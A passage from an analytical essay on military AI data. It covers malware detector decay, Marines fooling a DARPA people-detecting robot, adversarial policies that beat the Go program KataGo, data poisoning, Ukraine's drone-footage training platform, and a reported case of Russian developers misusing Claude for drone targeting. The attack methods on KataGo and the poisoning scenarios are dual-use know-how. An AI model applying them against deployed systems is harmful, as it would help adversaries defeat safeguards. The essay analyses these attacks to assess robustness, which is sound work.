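| 2 years | 24,000 | 8,115 |
| 5 years | 60,000 | 8,648 |
| 10 years | 120,000 | 8,656 |

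The last five years of labelling double the size of the archive but increase its value by only 0.1%. Labelling 2,000 examples a month instead of 1,000 would double its value, but the organisation would have to pay for the extra work every year. The model may overestimate the value of old data, because it assumes they can become useless but never harmful.

Data can also go out of date while it is being processed. Kan and colleagues took their apps from AndroZoo, an archive of more than 22.6 million apps. They estimated that extracting features from the whole archive would take their three high-end servers close to three years. More servers would have shortened this, but they chose to use a sample of about 1%. For a detector that must recognise this month's malware, a smaller sample that is ready sooner can be more useful than the whole archive.

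### What carries over to physical warfare

Most military equipment changes much more slowly than malware. A T-72 tank still has much the same hull as when MSTAR's radar recorded it in the 1990s. If pictures of hulls lose half their value in ten years instead of six months, the archive of 120,000 examples would be worth about 86,600 new ones, ten times as much as in the malware case. But camouflage, added armour and the places where crews hide their tanks can change within months. A single shelf life for a tank detector would therefore be misleading, and an army would do better to measure the detector's performance on old and new configurations separately.

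Malware researchers also have far more examples than armies do. Antivirus products label millions of files automatically, while an army may have only a few dozen images of an opponent's new vehicle and need specialists to label them. With so few images, the army may be unable to tell a real decline in accuracy from chance. If a detector finds 18 of 20 vehicles in one quarter and 15 of 20 in the next, the fall from 90% to 75% could easily be chance.

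Malware authors can buy antivirus software and revise a program until it gets through, but a tank crew that puts up a new camouflage net rarely learns whether it hid the tank from the enemy's algorithm. This may be another reason to expect detection accuracy to decline more slowly on the battlefield, at least until an opponent captures a working system or works out from its strikes what it can and cannot detect.

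Time-ordered testing carries over well from malware detection to military AI, and it costs little if the archive records dates. A developer working with drone video can test on flights later than those used for training, instead of on randomly chosen frames. The 18th Airborne Corps has a 90-day update cycle for Maven, so it could measure decay by testing each version on the next 90 days of imagery before the developers train on that imagery.

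A decay rate measured in peacetime, like a peacetime forecast of spare parts, may not hold in war. Measuring it again during the fighting requires a steady supply of newly labelled examples, and few armies outside Ukraine have one. Steier and colleagues also wrote mainly for large organisations such as headquarters, which have the bandwidth and computing power to update their systems regularly. A ship that spends eight months at sea without a reliable link would need a detector that stays accurate for at least that long, however often headquarters retrained its own.

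## Marines and Go players: opponents who look for the gaps

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, let a group of Marines try to sneak up on a robot built to detect people. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes the test in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). The robot was an early prototype from Squad X, a programme to warn infantry squads of anyone approaching. Marines walked around in front of it for six days to supply training data. Then, according to Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023), they put it in the middle of a traffic circle, and eight of them tried to get close enough to touch it without being detected.

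The robot detected none of them. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and one walked behind branches from a fir tree. According to Scharre, the system had learned to detect people walking, and nobody in the test looked like a person walking. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* quotes Phil Root, a DARPA official, as saying that a tank looks like a tank even when it moves, while a person looks different when walking, standing or carrying a weapon. A system that detects people therefore has to recognise more shapes than one that detects tanks.

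The story is an anecdote that Root told Scharre from memory, and the published versions give no detection rate for Marines who walked up to the robot undisguised. If the robot often missed those Marines too, the disguises explain less than they seem to. Even eight independent misses would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to 37%, and these were not independent, because two of the Marines shared a box. The date of the test is unclear. DARPA told Business Insider that the next experiment exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment, but gave no figures. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do by 2023.

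The test still shows what an adaptive opponent can do. The Marines had watched the engineers collect the data, so they knew what it contained, and they found several gaps in it in only a day.

### From the average case to the worst case

An ordinary test score estimates a system's average error, in which each condition x counts according to how often it occurs:

average error = Σ P(x) × error(x)

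An adaptive opponent chooses the condition himself. If A is the set of conditions he can produce, the army should expect something closer to

worst-case error = the largest error(x) for any x in A

Suppose a disguise always fools the system but appears in only one of every 10,000 test images. It adds 0.01 percentage points to the average error, which no evaluator would notice, but an opponent who knows about the disguise can use it every time.

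An opponent has to find a gap before he can exploit it, and his chance of finding one depends on how many conditions he can try. If a detector handles 99% of the conditions he could create and he tries 100 of them at random, the chance that he finds at least one gap is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The table gives the chance for other cases.

| Share of conditions handled | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
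|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If the defender removes nine tenths of the gaps but the opponent makes ten times as many attempts, the opponent's chance of finding one barely changes. In the radar example, with its roughly two million combinations of vehicle, angle and surroundings, 99% coverage would leave about 20,700 gaps and 99.99% would leave about 207. To reduce an opponent's chance of finding a gap in 100 attempts from 63% to 1%, the army would have to find and close about 20,500 gaps.

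The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and it can overstate or understate the opponent's chance. If his 100 disguises are variations on ten ideas, and all the variations of an idea succeed or fail together, he has in effect made ten attempts and his chance is 10%. But an opponent who knows the training data won't choose at random. If each of his ideas has a 10% chance of working, ten attempts give him a 65% chance.

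### Go as a controlled experiment

Researchers can't ask Marines to try a million disguises, but they can run that kind of search against a program that plays the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The best programs have been far stronger than people for years. They generate their own training data by playing against themselves, so nobody has to collect it. If a huge supply of accurate examples were enough to remove a system's gaps, we would expect these programs to have none.

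In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to propose moves and estimate the chance of winning, and it searches through possible continuations before each move. The researchers froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, called an adversarial policy, solely to beat it. The adversary started with random moves and practised against early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

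The first exploit tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

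They repeated the process against the version with the rule, and the new attacker found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, which KataGo's network wrongly treats as safe. This attack won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough, Wang and colleagues estimate, to make it much stronger than the best human players. The attack still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions, which takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. Like the Air Force program in Simpson's test, KataGo was highly confident when it was wrong, typically putting its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until the move before.

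The attacking program is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the ring strategy from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. For comparison, The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 this July after receiving a two-stone head start. He described KataGo's weakness as "too perfect", since it takes no desperate risks when behind, and he won the deciding game by playing calmly for territory. The 2026 version of KataGo had years of extra training, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they do show that a program's strength in normal games is a poor guide to how well it resists an opponent with the right trick.

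Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness until a deliberate search found both. For the same reason, an army should be cautious about a detector with a good record in exercises where nobody tried hard to fool it.

### Training on the attacks

One response is to add the missing examples to the training data. KataGo's developer did this in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) by training new attackers against each.

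Their second defence was a simulated arms race. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo with the latest attacker as its opponent in 18% of practice games, then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its analysis of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Some researchers had suspected that the older design caused KataGo to misjudge large rings.

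The table shows how often new attackers won. A dash means the researchers gave no figure for that level of search. The last column compares the computing used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it was built on, with that used to train its target.

| Program attacked | Wins at 512 positions per move | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 | Attacker's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (2022) | – | 97% | – | 10% |
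| Trained on ring positions, December 2023, ring attack | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023, "gift" attack | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race, last attacker in the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine-round arms race, attacker trained separately | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Vision transformer | – | – | 78% | 467% |

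Both kinds of training on attacks worked well against known ones. Against the May 2023 version of KataGo, the original ring attacker won none of 50 games. In the arms race, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the attacker it had trained against in over 95% of games. The new attackers that succeeded mostly used rings again, but with a different size or shape or a different group of stones inside. Tseng and colleagues say that these differences are subtle to people and that an amateur could defend against all of these attacks almost every time.

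The new "gift" attack induces KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. It depends on a rule against repeating earlier positions, which almost never affects a game. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, KataGo's developer reported that the network's predictions in these positions did not change at all when the rule changed. KataGo had not learned when the rule mattered because it had been irrelevant in nearly all of its training games.

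The developer explains the rings in a similar way. They are rare when KataGo plays itself, but they vary in so many ways that the number of distinct situations is enormous, and each attacker probably finds one or two flaws and stops looking. A comment on *Go has been un-solved* suggests that a simple rule for judging whether a group is safe works in more than 99.9% of cases, so training does little to teach the network the more complicated correct rule. The commenter was only about 70% sure of this, but it fits the arithmetic above, because an attacker who can play unlimited games will find a gap of 0.1%.

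The transformer's losses are evidence against the theory that the type of network caused the weakness. Even the original attacker, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games against it. But the transformer was a weaker player than KataGo and had far less training, so its 78% loss rate is little guide to how a transformer as strong as KataGo would do. Tseng and colleagues mention a hybrid of the two designs that resisted ring positions better than an ordinary network of similar size but remained vulnerable. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists these exploits among KataGo's imperfections, although it did not retest them.

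The arms race also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. After the nine rounds, it lost 66% of its games against the undefended version it started from, with equal search. A tank detector hardened in the same way might miss more undisguised tanks, which are still most of the tanks it will encounter.

These results leave some room for optimism, partly because nine rounds may have been too few. Training against any one known attack took little computing. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so Tseng and colleagues think a faster way to produce many varied attacks might eventually make a program robust.

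The defences also raised the attacker's costs. At an assumed $1 per hour for one graphics processor, the first exploit would have cost about $500 and the original ring attack about $53,000. The successful attack on the May 2024 version would have cost $88,000, and the last attacker in the arms race $176,000, which might deter an amateur but would not deter a state.

The simplest repair, a single instruction on passing, held up best. It left KataGo about as strong as before, and the ring attacker won no games by getting around it. Engineers could give the Squad X robot a similar rule, such as raising an alarm when anything as big as a person moves towards it. The robot would then detect someone approaching inside a cardboard box without training on pictures of that, but it would also raise alarms for large dogs and shopping trolleys.

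### What an enemy in war lacks

The researchers had advantages that a battlefield enemy would lack. They could run KataGo's network on any position as often as they liked, and KataGo did not change while they trained against it. They trained the ring attacker for 545 million steps. Eight Marines with one afternoon, or a tank company with a few nets, can't search for weaknesses on that scale.

The automated attack did badly without access to the target's network. Wang and colleagues' ring attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong programs, partly because it chose its moves as if they would play like KataGo. Their Go expert did much better, because a person can understand the idea behind a trick and adapt it. The expert regularly beat somebody else's bot without access to its network. Other players have since used rings against several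 more programs, including commercial ones. An army that keeps its detector secret therefore gains some protection against automated search, but less against an enemy who has studied a similar system.

An enemy may easily get a system similar to the one it wants to defeat. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) warns that adapting a public model to military use changes only a small part of it, so weaknesses that an enemy finds in the public version would probably remain. Models developed in secret would be safer but cost more. The paper also recommends using several different models for the same task, so that one trick can't defeat them all. If two models each have gaps in 1% of conditions, and the gaps are unrelated, only 0.01% of conditions defeat both. The Go results suggest that this estimate is too hopeful, because rings worked against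 programs from several organisations and against two types of network. Those programs had probably learned in much the same way from the same kind of games. Two detectors with different sensors would be less likely to share a weakness than two trained on the same pictures.

Military systems can be updated too. An enemy who discovered a weakness in Maven might have only until the next 90-day update to exploit it, provided that somebody noticed the problem. KataGo's developer could see every loss and add the position to its training. But when a disguised vehicle gets past a detector, there may be no record of the failure and nobody to tell the developers what to add.

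The enemy also risks losses each time he tries a disguise. If a detector handles 99% of disguises, and he loses a vehicle every time one fails, he will lose an average of 99 vehicles before the first success. He could test disguises on cheap decoys instead, but he would still need to find out which ones the detector missed, which is far harder for a tank crew than for a malware author. A disguise must also leave the soldiers able to fight. They can't somersault 300 metres while carrying a mortar, and any sentry would notice a moving cardboard box, even if it fools an algorithm.

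Some changes are cheap, however. In *The Battle with Data*, Whitty (2022), a Marine officer, suggests that American forces could frustrate an enemy's algorithms by painting an aircraft a different shade or slightly changing its radio-frequency characteristics, which could make the enemy's earlier recordings less useful. He also wants units to keep track of what an enemy could have recorded, train only in suitable light and cloud, and have more shielded hangars. Those measures cost far more than paint and would interfere with training. So the set of conditions that matters, A in the formula above, contains only the changes an enemy can afford and still fight with. This set is much smaller than everything he could physically do, and a defender who can estimate its limits knows where to spend money on data.

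### Corrupting the data itself

All of these attacks take place after training. Whitty distinguishes them from poisoning, in which an enemy tampers with the data before the system learns from it. The enemy might break into a database, but can also poison the data from outside by controlling what the other side records. Suppose the enemy keeps the same covers on its missile launchers for years and removes them when war begins. The peacetime pictures are all genuine and correctly labelled, but a detector trained on them may have learned to look for the covers. Held-out images from the same years would show the covers too, so the detector would still score well in testing.

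More data can make such a deception more convincing. Suppose an army records an enemy radar to learn its usual frequency. Genuine recordings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 MHz, but the enemy arranges for 5% of the recordings to be 200 MHz too high. The average is then 0.05 × 200 = 10 MHz too high, however many recordings the army makes. With 100 recordings, the standard error is about 4.5 MHz, and an analyst might still suspect that something is wrong. With 10,000, the standard error falls to about 0.45 MHz, so the estimate is very precise but still 10 MHz too high.

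One statistical remedy is to use the median, the middle value when all the recordings are put in order, which would be off by less than 1 MHz in this example. But the median works only while most of the recordings are genuine. An enemy controls everything his own radar transmits, and if he saves a different frequency for wartime, all the peacetime recordings are misleading and taking their median won't help.

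This problem is central to Tom Stefanick's *Why the AI revolution hasn’t swept the military*, published by Brookings. He argues that commercial data are mostly cooperative, since people post and label their own pictures and few try to corrupt the data. Military adversaries try to keep each other from collecting data, or to make sure the other side collects the wrong data. In electronic warfare, where each side tries to jam or deceive the other's sensors and radio links, he considers the kind of learning that worked for Go much more difficult. A Go program sees the whole board and learns who won every game, while a jamming crew may see only part of what the enemy is doing and never learn whether the jamming worked.

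The title is dated now that Maven is in wide use, but the argument concerns a particular kind of data and is still sound. Stefanick names areas where it applies less. Autonomous vehicles mostly rely on control algorithms that engineers design by hand, using data that an adversary can't easily falsify. Satellites can watch large areas for changes in construction, shipbuilding and transport. An enemy might fake some of those changes, but would have to keep this up for years at the scale of a shipyard while building the real ships somewhere else.

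## Ukraine's combat footage: training on data from a current war

Ukrainian drones have filmed Russian vehicles and soldiers for nearly five years, including four full winters, and Ukraine now lets companies train AI on part of the footage. This is the strongest case for collecting more data, because the footage shows the opponent's real equipment in the terrain where the finished systems will be used, and the collection grows as the opponent changes.

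### From a drone's camera to a labelled image

Most of the images come from DELTA, the battle-management system that Ukrainian units use to share drone video and enemy positions. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that the team behind DELTA also built Avengers Labs, the platform where companies train their models. Detection software in DELTA searches more than 100,000 drone video streams a month.

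Turning a stream into training data means choosing still frames and labelling the objects in them, usually by drawing a box around each one and naming it. The ministry anonymises the data and releases them after a delay to avoid endangering its soldiers, as LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026) reports.

UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, which summarizes a November 2026 New York Times report, describes the remaining steps. A developer decides what the weapon should attack and assembles thousands or tens of thousands of images of that target from a menu with entries such as tanks in winter or trucks at night. The model trains on them in a "sandbox", an isolated computer system. The developer counts the model's false detections and missed targets, and loads the model onto a drone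 once both counts are low enough. Before launch, a soldier selects a target, such as "tanks", from the weapon's own menu.

Companies can't watch the videos they train on. This helps keep Russia from getting the archive, but engineers usually find out why a model fails by looking at the images it got wrong. If a model that detects tanks in winter relies on tracks in the snow, engineers can't tell that from its score alone. The sandbox could still let developers run Shaya's test for reliance on the background without showing anyone the images.

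### Hours, frames and objects

Published figures for the size of Ukraine's archives use different units. The Ukrainian ministry reports 5 million annotated frames for Avengers Labs. The UK Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms* counts over 6 million object detections. If both figures describe the same images, each frame has about 1.2 detections on average. Summaries of the New York Times report mention five million videos, which would be a far larger collection. The ministry's count of frames is the better guide because the ministry holds the data.

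Enabled Intelligence, an American data-labelling company, has a separate collection. *Half a Million Hours of Ukraine Drone Footage Added to AI Dataset* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that it contains more than 500,000 hours of footage and is open to NATO and Ukrainian users. That figure doesn't show how many objects are labelled.

A third archive belongs to OCHI, a non-profit system that shows commanders the video from nearby drone crews side by side. Its founder said in 2024 that it had stored two million hours of video from over 15,000 crews and was adding five or six terabytes a day, according to Reuters' *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, gives the same figure for the government's portal and may have confused the two.

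| Collection | Published size | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Avengers Labs, Ukrainian figure | 5 million | Annotated frames |
| Avengers Labs, British figure | Over 6 million | Detections of objects |
| Enabled Intelligence | More than 500,000 | Hours of footage |
| OCHI, in 2024 | 2 million | Hours of footage |

At 30 frames a second, 5 million consecutive frames would last 46 hours, while Enabled Intelligence's 500,000 hours of video contain 54 billion frames. Developers can train a detector directly on labelled frames, but somebody has to search the raw video first. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to watch it all at normal speed.

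Frames from one flight also resemble one another, so 5 million frames contain less information than 5 million separate photographs. Statisticians estimate the loss with the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of frames, m is the number from each flight, and ρ measures how alike the frames of one flight are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In March the Ukrainian defence minister said that the images came from "tens of thousands of combat flights", as The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models* reports. With 50,000 flights, 100 frames from each and a ρ of 0.5, the 5 million frames are worth about 99,000 independent ones.

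Taking 200 frames from each flight instead of 100 would double the labelling work and raise the effective number by only 0.5%, while doubling the number of flights would double the effective number. The formula applies to averages, and a neural network may gain more from similar frames than the formula implies, but it explains why a continuing war, with new flights over different ground every day, is so valuable as a source.

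The total also matters less to a developer than the number of images of a given target in given conditions. A model trained on 10,000 images of tanks in winter uses 0.2% of the archive.

### Who can use the data

Mykhailo Fedorov announced the plan to share the data in January 2026, a week after he became defence minister. He called the data one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations with other countries, according to The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage*. He opened the data to allies on 12 March (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). Partners could train models on the videos but not take possession of them, according to Lawfare.

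Britain became the first foreign partner on the platform. It had agreed in June 2025 to connect Ukrainian battlefield data to its production lines (ASDNews, *Front Line Drone Technology to Fuel UK*, 2025). The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, signed on 24 August 2026, promised cooperation, starting with pilot projects, but created no legal obligations.

The two defence ministries published terms for companies on 25 September. Britain will choose up to 12 firms, whose proposals must meet both countries' military requirements. The firms must pass Ukrainian export-control checks and cannot download the dataset. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, notes that Ukraine had previously shared combat data with allies but had never given a foreign country access to its training infrastructure. In November Denmark signed its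 own access agreement, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Україна та Данія підписали ряд документів про стратегічну співпрацю у сфері ШІ*.

Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos* reports that Ukraine charges nothing for the data but requires companies to give its army licences for any software they develop using the data. The data are therefore cheap for a British company, but only because Ukraine has already collected them by fighting a war. An army could not commission the same collection in peacetime.

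The people in the videos did not consent to this use. The footage shows soldiers and drivers trying to dodge attacking drones, according to United24 Media's *How Ukraine's exclusive war data trains AI*. Slovo i Dilo's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026) reports that the licences contain no human-rights clauses and that Ukraine considers the recipients' governments responsible for obeying the laws of war.

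### Russia's platform

Russia's Ministry of Defence said in October that it had built a similar service. *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays the ministry's claim that more than 40 organisations have joined and that developers can use processed footage from several types of drone. The ministry did not say how many frames or hours of footage there are. UNIAN partly confirms the ministry's account by citing the New York Times report, which found that Russia is collecting military data for AI, but that nobody outside the country knows how it handles the data or whether it shares them with Iran, China and North Korea.

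There is better evidence of a much smaller effort. CNA's *Russian team ‘misused’ Claude AI to train a killer drone* (2026), a commentary on a report by the AI company Anthropic, describes a few developers in Russia, probably freelancers, who trained targeting software on Ukrainian combat footage scraped from unknown sources. They sorted the footage into "enemy" and "friendly" and tested the software against a simulated target in the Donetsk region. Ukraine's restrictions on Avengers Labs can't prevent this, because soldiers, journalists and researchers have already published so much video of the war.

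The restrictions also apply only inside the sandbox. Once a model is on an attack drone, it can fall into Russian hands, because some drones will crash without exploding. If Russian engineers could extract a working model from the wreckage, they could test it on millions of altered pictures to find what it misses, much as the researchers searched for weaknesses in KataGo. Encryption would make this harder, and frequent updates would shorten the time in which the results were useful.

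### What the detection figures mean

The Ukrainian ministry's most specific claim is that software trained on the Avengers dataset detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time, but the ministry doesn't describe the test. Calculating that percentage requires knowing how many targets there were, including the ones the software missed.

If analysts made that count by watching the same video, the detection rate may be overstated. Say an area contains 1,000 vehicles and analysts find 700 of them. Software that detects 490 of those scores 70%. If the other 300 are so well hidden that the software misses them too, its real detection rate is 49%. Later footage, captured documents or a search on the ground could reveal some of the missed vehicles.

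The ministry's 70% is higher than the roughly 60% that Maven, trained mainly on desert images, scored in 2024. Local data could explain the difference, but the ministry's figure is two years newer, covers infantry and aircraft as well as vehicles, and comes from drone video instead of a mixture of imagery. It is also an average over all seasons, which could hide a much lower score in winter.

A company that already uses its model in combat told the New York Times that false positives during training were below 5%. That figure could mean two things. A drone might check 10,000 images, of which 100 show a tank, and detect 70 of the tanks. If fewer than 5% of its alarms are wrong, it raises at most three false alarms. If it wrongly flags 5% of the images without a tank, it raises 495, and seven out of eight alarms are false. In either case, a result from training is weak evidence of how the model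 will perform in a new month or on a different stretch of the front, as the time-ordered tests of malware detectors showed.

Other official numbers measure activity rather than how often the software is right. LB.ua reports that more than 30 Ukrainian companies train models on the platform and that three of the resulting products are in combat use. Reuters reported in 2024 that Avengers, the ministry's older system for collecting and searching video, was spotting 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. At that rate it would spot 624,000 in a year, so it almost certainly counted many of them more than once.

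The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* is about a separate platform for models that detect and intercept drones. The ministry says real data significantly improve accuracy, but gives no accuracy figures with or without them. It also mentions technology that automates 95% of the interception process, which is the share of the work automated, not the share of interceptions that succeed.

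### Drone guidance with and without AI

*Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* (Bondar, 2024), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described AI in Ukraine as still experimental and used overwhelmingly for supporting functions. The use of AI has spread since. According to UNIAN, most AI drones still need a pilot to confirm the target before a strike, but both Russia and Ukraine have used a small number that need no confirmation.

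The Ukrainian ministry describes two common ways to use models trained on its data. In one, the operator picks a target and the drone steers itself during the last part of the flight. In the other, the drone enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and attacks.

They require very different amounts of recognition. A drone that only has to hit a chosen target can compare each frame with the previous one and keep the same patch of the image in the centre. It need not know that the patch is a tank. A drone that searches by itself must tell a tank from everything else in the area, often from much further away. With a camera 640 pixels wide and a 90° view, an object of width W at distance d fills about

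640 × W / 2d pixels

A tank seven metres long is about 75 pixels wide at 30 metres, but only seven or eight at 300 metres, where some of the details that distinguish it from a truck are lost. This is one reason Kateryna Bondar told Reuters that image quality matters as well as dataset size, since models recognise targets by their shapes and colours.

The published claims include no hit rates for the same drones with and without AI guidance. Such a comparison would be useful, but it would mainly measure how well guidance works under jamming. If 100 pilots attack and 60 lose their radio link in the final seconds, the other 40 might score 30 hits. Guidance that works without the link and succeeds 70% of the time would score 70 hits in 100 attacks, more than double. A simple tracker never trained on labelled images of tanks might do the same.

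Measuring what the data contributed would require fitting identical drones with two versions of the search software, one trained on Ukrainian footage and one on other images. Crews would need to choose between the versions at random, because they might otherwise keep the better one for difficult targets and make it look worse. If the two versions hit 70% and 60% of the time, the difference would be twice its standard error after about 180 attacks with each.

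Ukraine uses enough drones to run this test and already records many outcomes. The ministry says DELTA logs more than 6,600 enemy targets hit every day. But a log of hits isn't enough, for the same reason that the Israeli archive of confirmed targets wasn't. The test would also need records of attacks that missed and of drones that attacked the wrong object.

Britain plans to measure how well drone vision software performs before buying it. In *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* (2026), the UK Ministry of Defence says it will assess competing suppliers on how well their models detect military objects, not only on written proposals. Suppliers who reach the second stage will get increasingly representative data, and the ministry will use feedback from live exercises. That should produce better evidence than a company's own training score, although an exercise in Britain won't include an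 opponent who tries as hard as the Russians do.

### Seasons, decoys and the pace of change

The platform's menu suggests that Ukraine has been filling known gaps in training data. Maven's algorithms could not recognise objects in snow in 2022, and developers can now request data showing tanks in winter, night scenes and thermal images. According to Portfolio's *Megkeseríti az oroszok életét Ukrajna új játékszere* (2024), deputy defence minister Kateryna Chernohorenko said that year that new data improved recognition even when equipment was partly covered or close in colour to its background, but she did not say by how much.

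The ministry's list of targets covers tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aircraft, but doesn't mention decoys. Combat footage could be especially useful for learning to recognise them, because a strike often reveals whether the label was right. A real tank may burn or explode, while an inflatable one collapses. If crews report this and somebody corrects the label, a convincing decoy that would otherwise stay in the training data as a tank becomes the kind of difficult negative example that the IDF lacked.

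Jamming can degrade training footage as well as disrupt a drone's flight. Video that reaches the operator by radio may contain static, frozen frames and compression errors, while software on board uses the camera's image before transmission. If the archive contains only the received video, developers are training on worse images than the software will process in flight. They could reduce the mismatch by adding artificial noise to some images and recording others on board, though few attack drones return with their recordings.

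The speed of change is harder to deal with. cUAS Hub's *UK and Ukraine strike three-year drone technology pact* reports that drone designs on the Ukrainian front change about every six weeks. Many of those changes probably affect radios or software, which a camera can't see. But when a change alters a drone's appearance, the delay before release matters, as does the time needed to label images, train a model and install it.

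If the enemy changes its drones every six weeks and the whole process takes two, a model matches the current design for four weeks out of six. If the process takes four weeks, the model matches for only two. If it takes six or more, every new model arrives after the enemy has changed designs again. Maven's 90-day cycle would miss at least one design entirely. The Ukrainian ministry says it updates the dataset regularly but hasn't announced how often, or how long the security delay lasts, so outsiders can't tell which case applies.

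Tank hulls change slowly, so old images of them stay useful. Shortening the security delay for images of new equipment might therefore help more than greatly increasing the total number of frames. Once cropped, these images reveal little about Ukrainian positions.

### Using the footage in other wars

Companies and allied governments want models they can use elsewhere too. Bondar told the New York Times that the data may work less well in conflicts with other types of weapons and equipment. The radar experiments support this concern, since accuracy fell steeply at new sites. The table shows what might transfer to three other settings, based on what the archive contains rather than on tests.

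| Setting | Likely to transfer | Likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic, against Russia | Russian vehicles, snow, thermal images | Months of darkness, open tundra, equipment made for extreme cold |
| Western Pacific, against China | Drones seen against the sky, guidance in the last seconds | Warships, Chinese vehicles, glare and spray |
| Large inhabited city | Soldiers and vehicles at short range | Crowds, civilian traffic, targets hidden by buildings |

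The Arctic is the easiest of the three, because the likely opponent, Russia, uses much of the same equipment as in Ukraine. Britain and Denmark also have more reason than most countries to prepare for a war with Russia. A Shahed attack drone should look similar against cloud over Kyiv and over Denmark. But a thermal camera may show a different pattern at −35°C than at −5°C, because an engine, a crew compartment and the ground lose heat at different rates. A few hundred new images from northern exercises might be enough to adjust the model.

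The Ukrainian images would mostly be a starting point for training systems to work in the Pacific. Training on ATRNet-STAR's radar images of vehicles helped little with ships, and training on Ukrainian pictures of trucks may also help little with destroyers. The British ministry's announcement mentions submarine hunting as a task for drone swarms. Daylight and thermal pictures of tanks can't help a drone detect a submarine underwater, but the same project might produce software that lets several drones divide up a search.

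Targets look different in a city, and they make up a smaller share of the objects in view. A truck near the front is much more likely to be military than one in a city of three million people. As with the missile launchers and decoys, a detector whose error rate for each type of truck stayed the same would produce far more false alarms in the city. It might also have learned from footage of the front that a person between ruined buildings is usually a soldier, and more of that footage would reinforce the lesson. The training data lacks ordinary examples, such as delivery drivers and people walking home, many of which an army could collect without a war.

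Some early British projects use Ukrainian data in conditions even less like those where it was collected. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* describes a trial that uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors around British bases, partly to detect protesters. Vibrations travel differently through different soils, and a protester at a fence may not move like a soldier under fire. But the base stays in one place, so its owners can record people walking past the cable every day until they have enough data, which is fairly cheap.

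Ukraine could estimate some of these losses in accuracy now. If a developer trained a detector on flights from the southern steppe and tested it on flights from the northern forests, the drop in accuracy would give a first estimate of the effect of changing terrain while the enemy stays the same. A second test could leave one type of vehicle out of training, then add ten, 100 or 1,000 images of it to measure how quickly the detector learns to recognise it. Both tests could run inside the sandbox if the anonymised frames still record the region and date.

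## Air combat agents: simulation in place of collection

A military that lacks combat footage can try to generate its training data in simulation. The best-known example is air combat, where DARPA and the US Air Force had software learn to dogfight in a simulator and later let it fly real jets. The software produced its own examples by fighting, so nobody had to record and label thousands of dogfights first.

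### How an agent learns to dogfight

The method is reinforcement learning. A program, called the agent, observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, training shifts the agent towards actions that bring a higher total reward. KataGo learned Go in much the same way.

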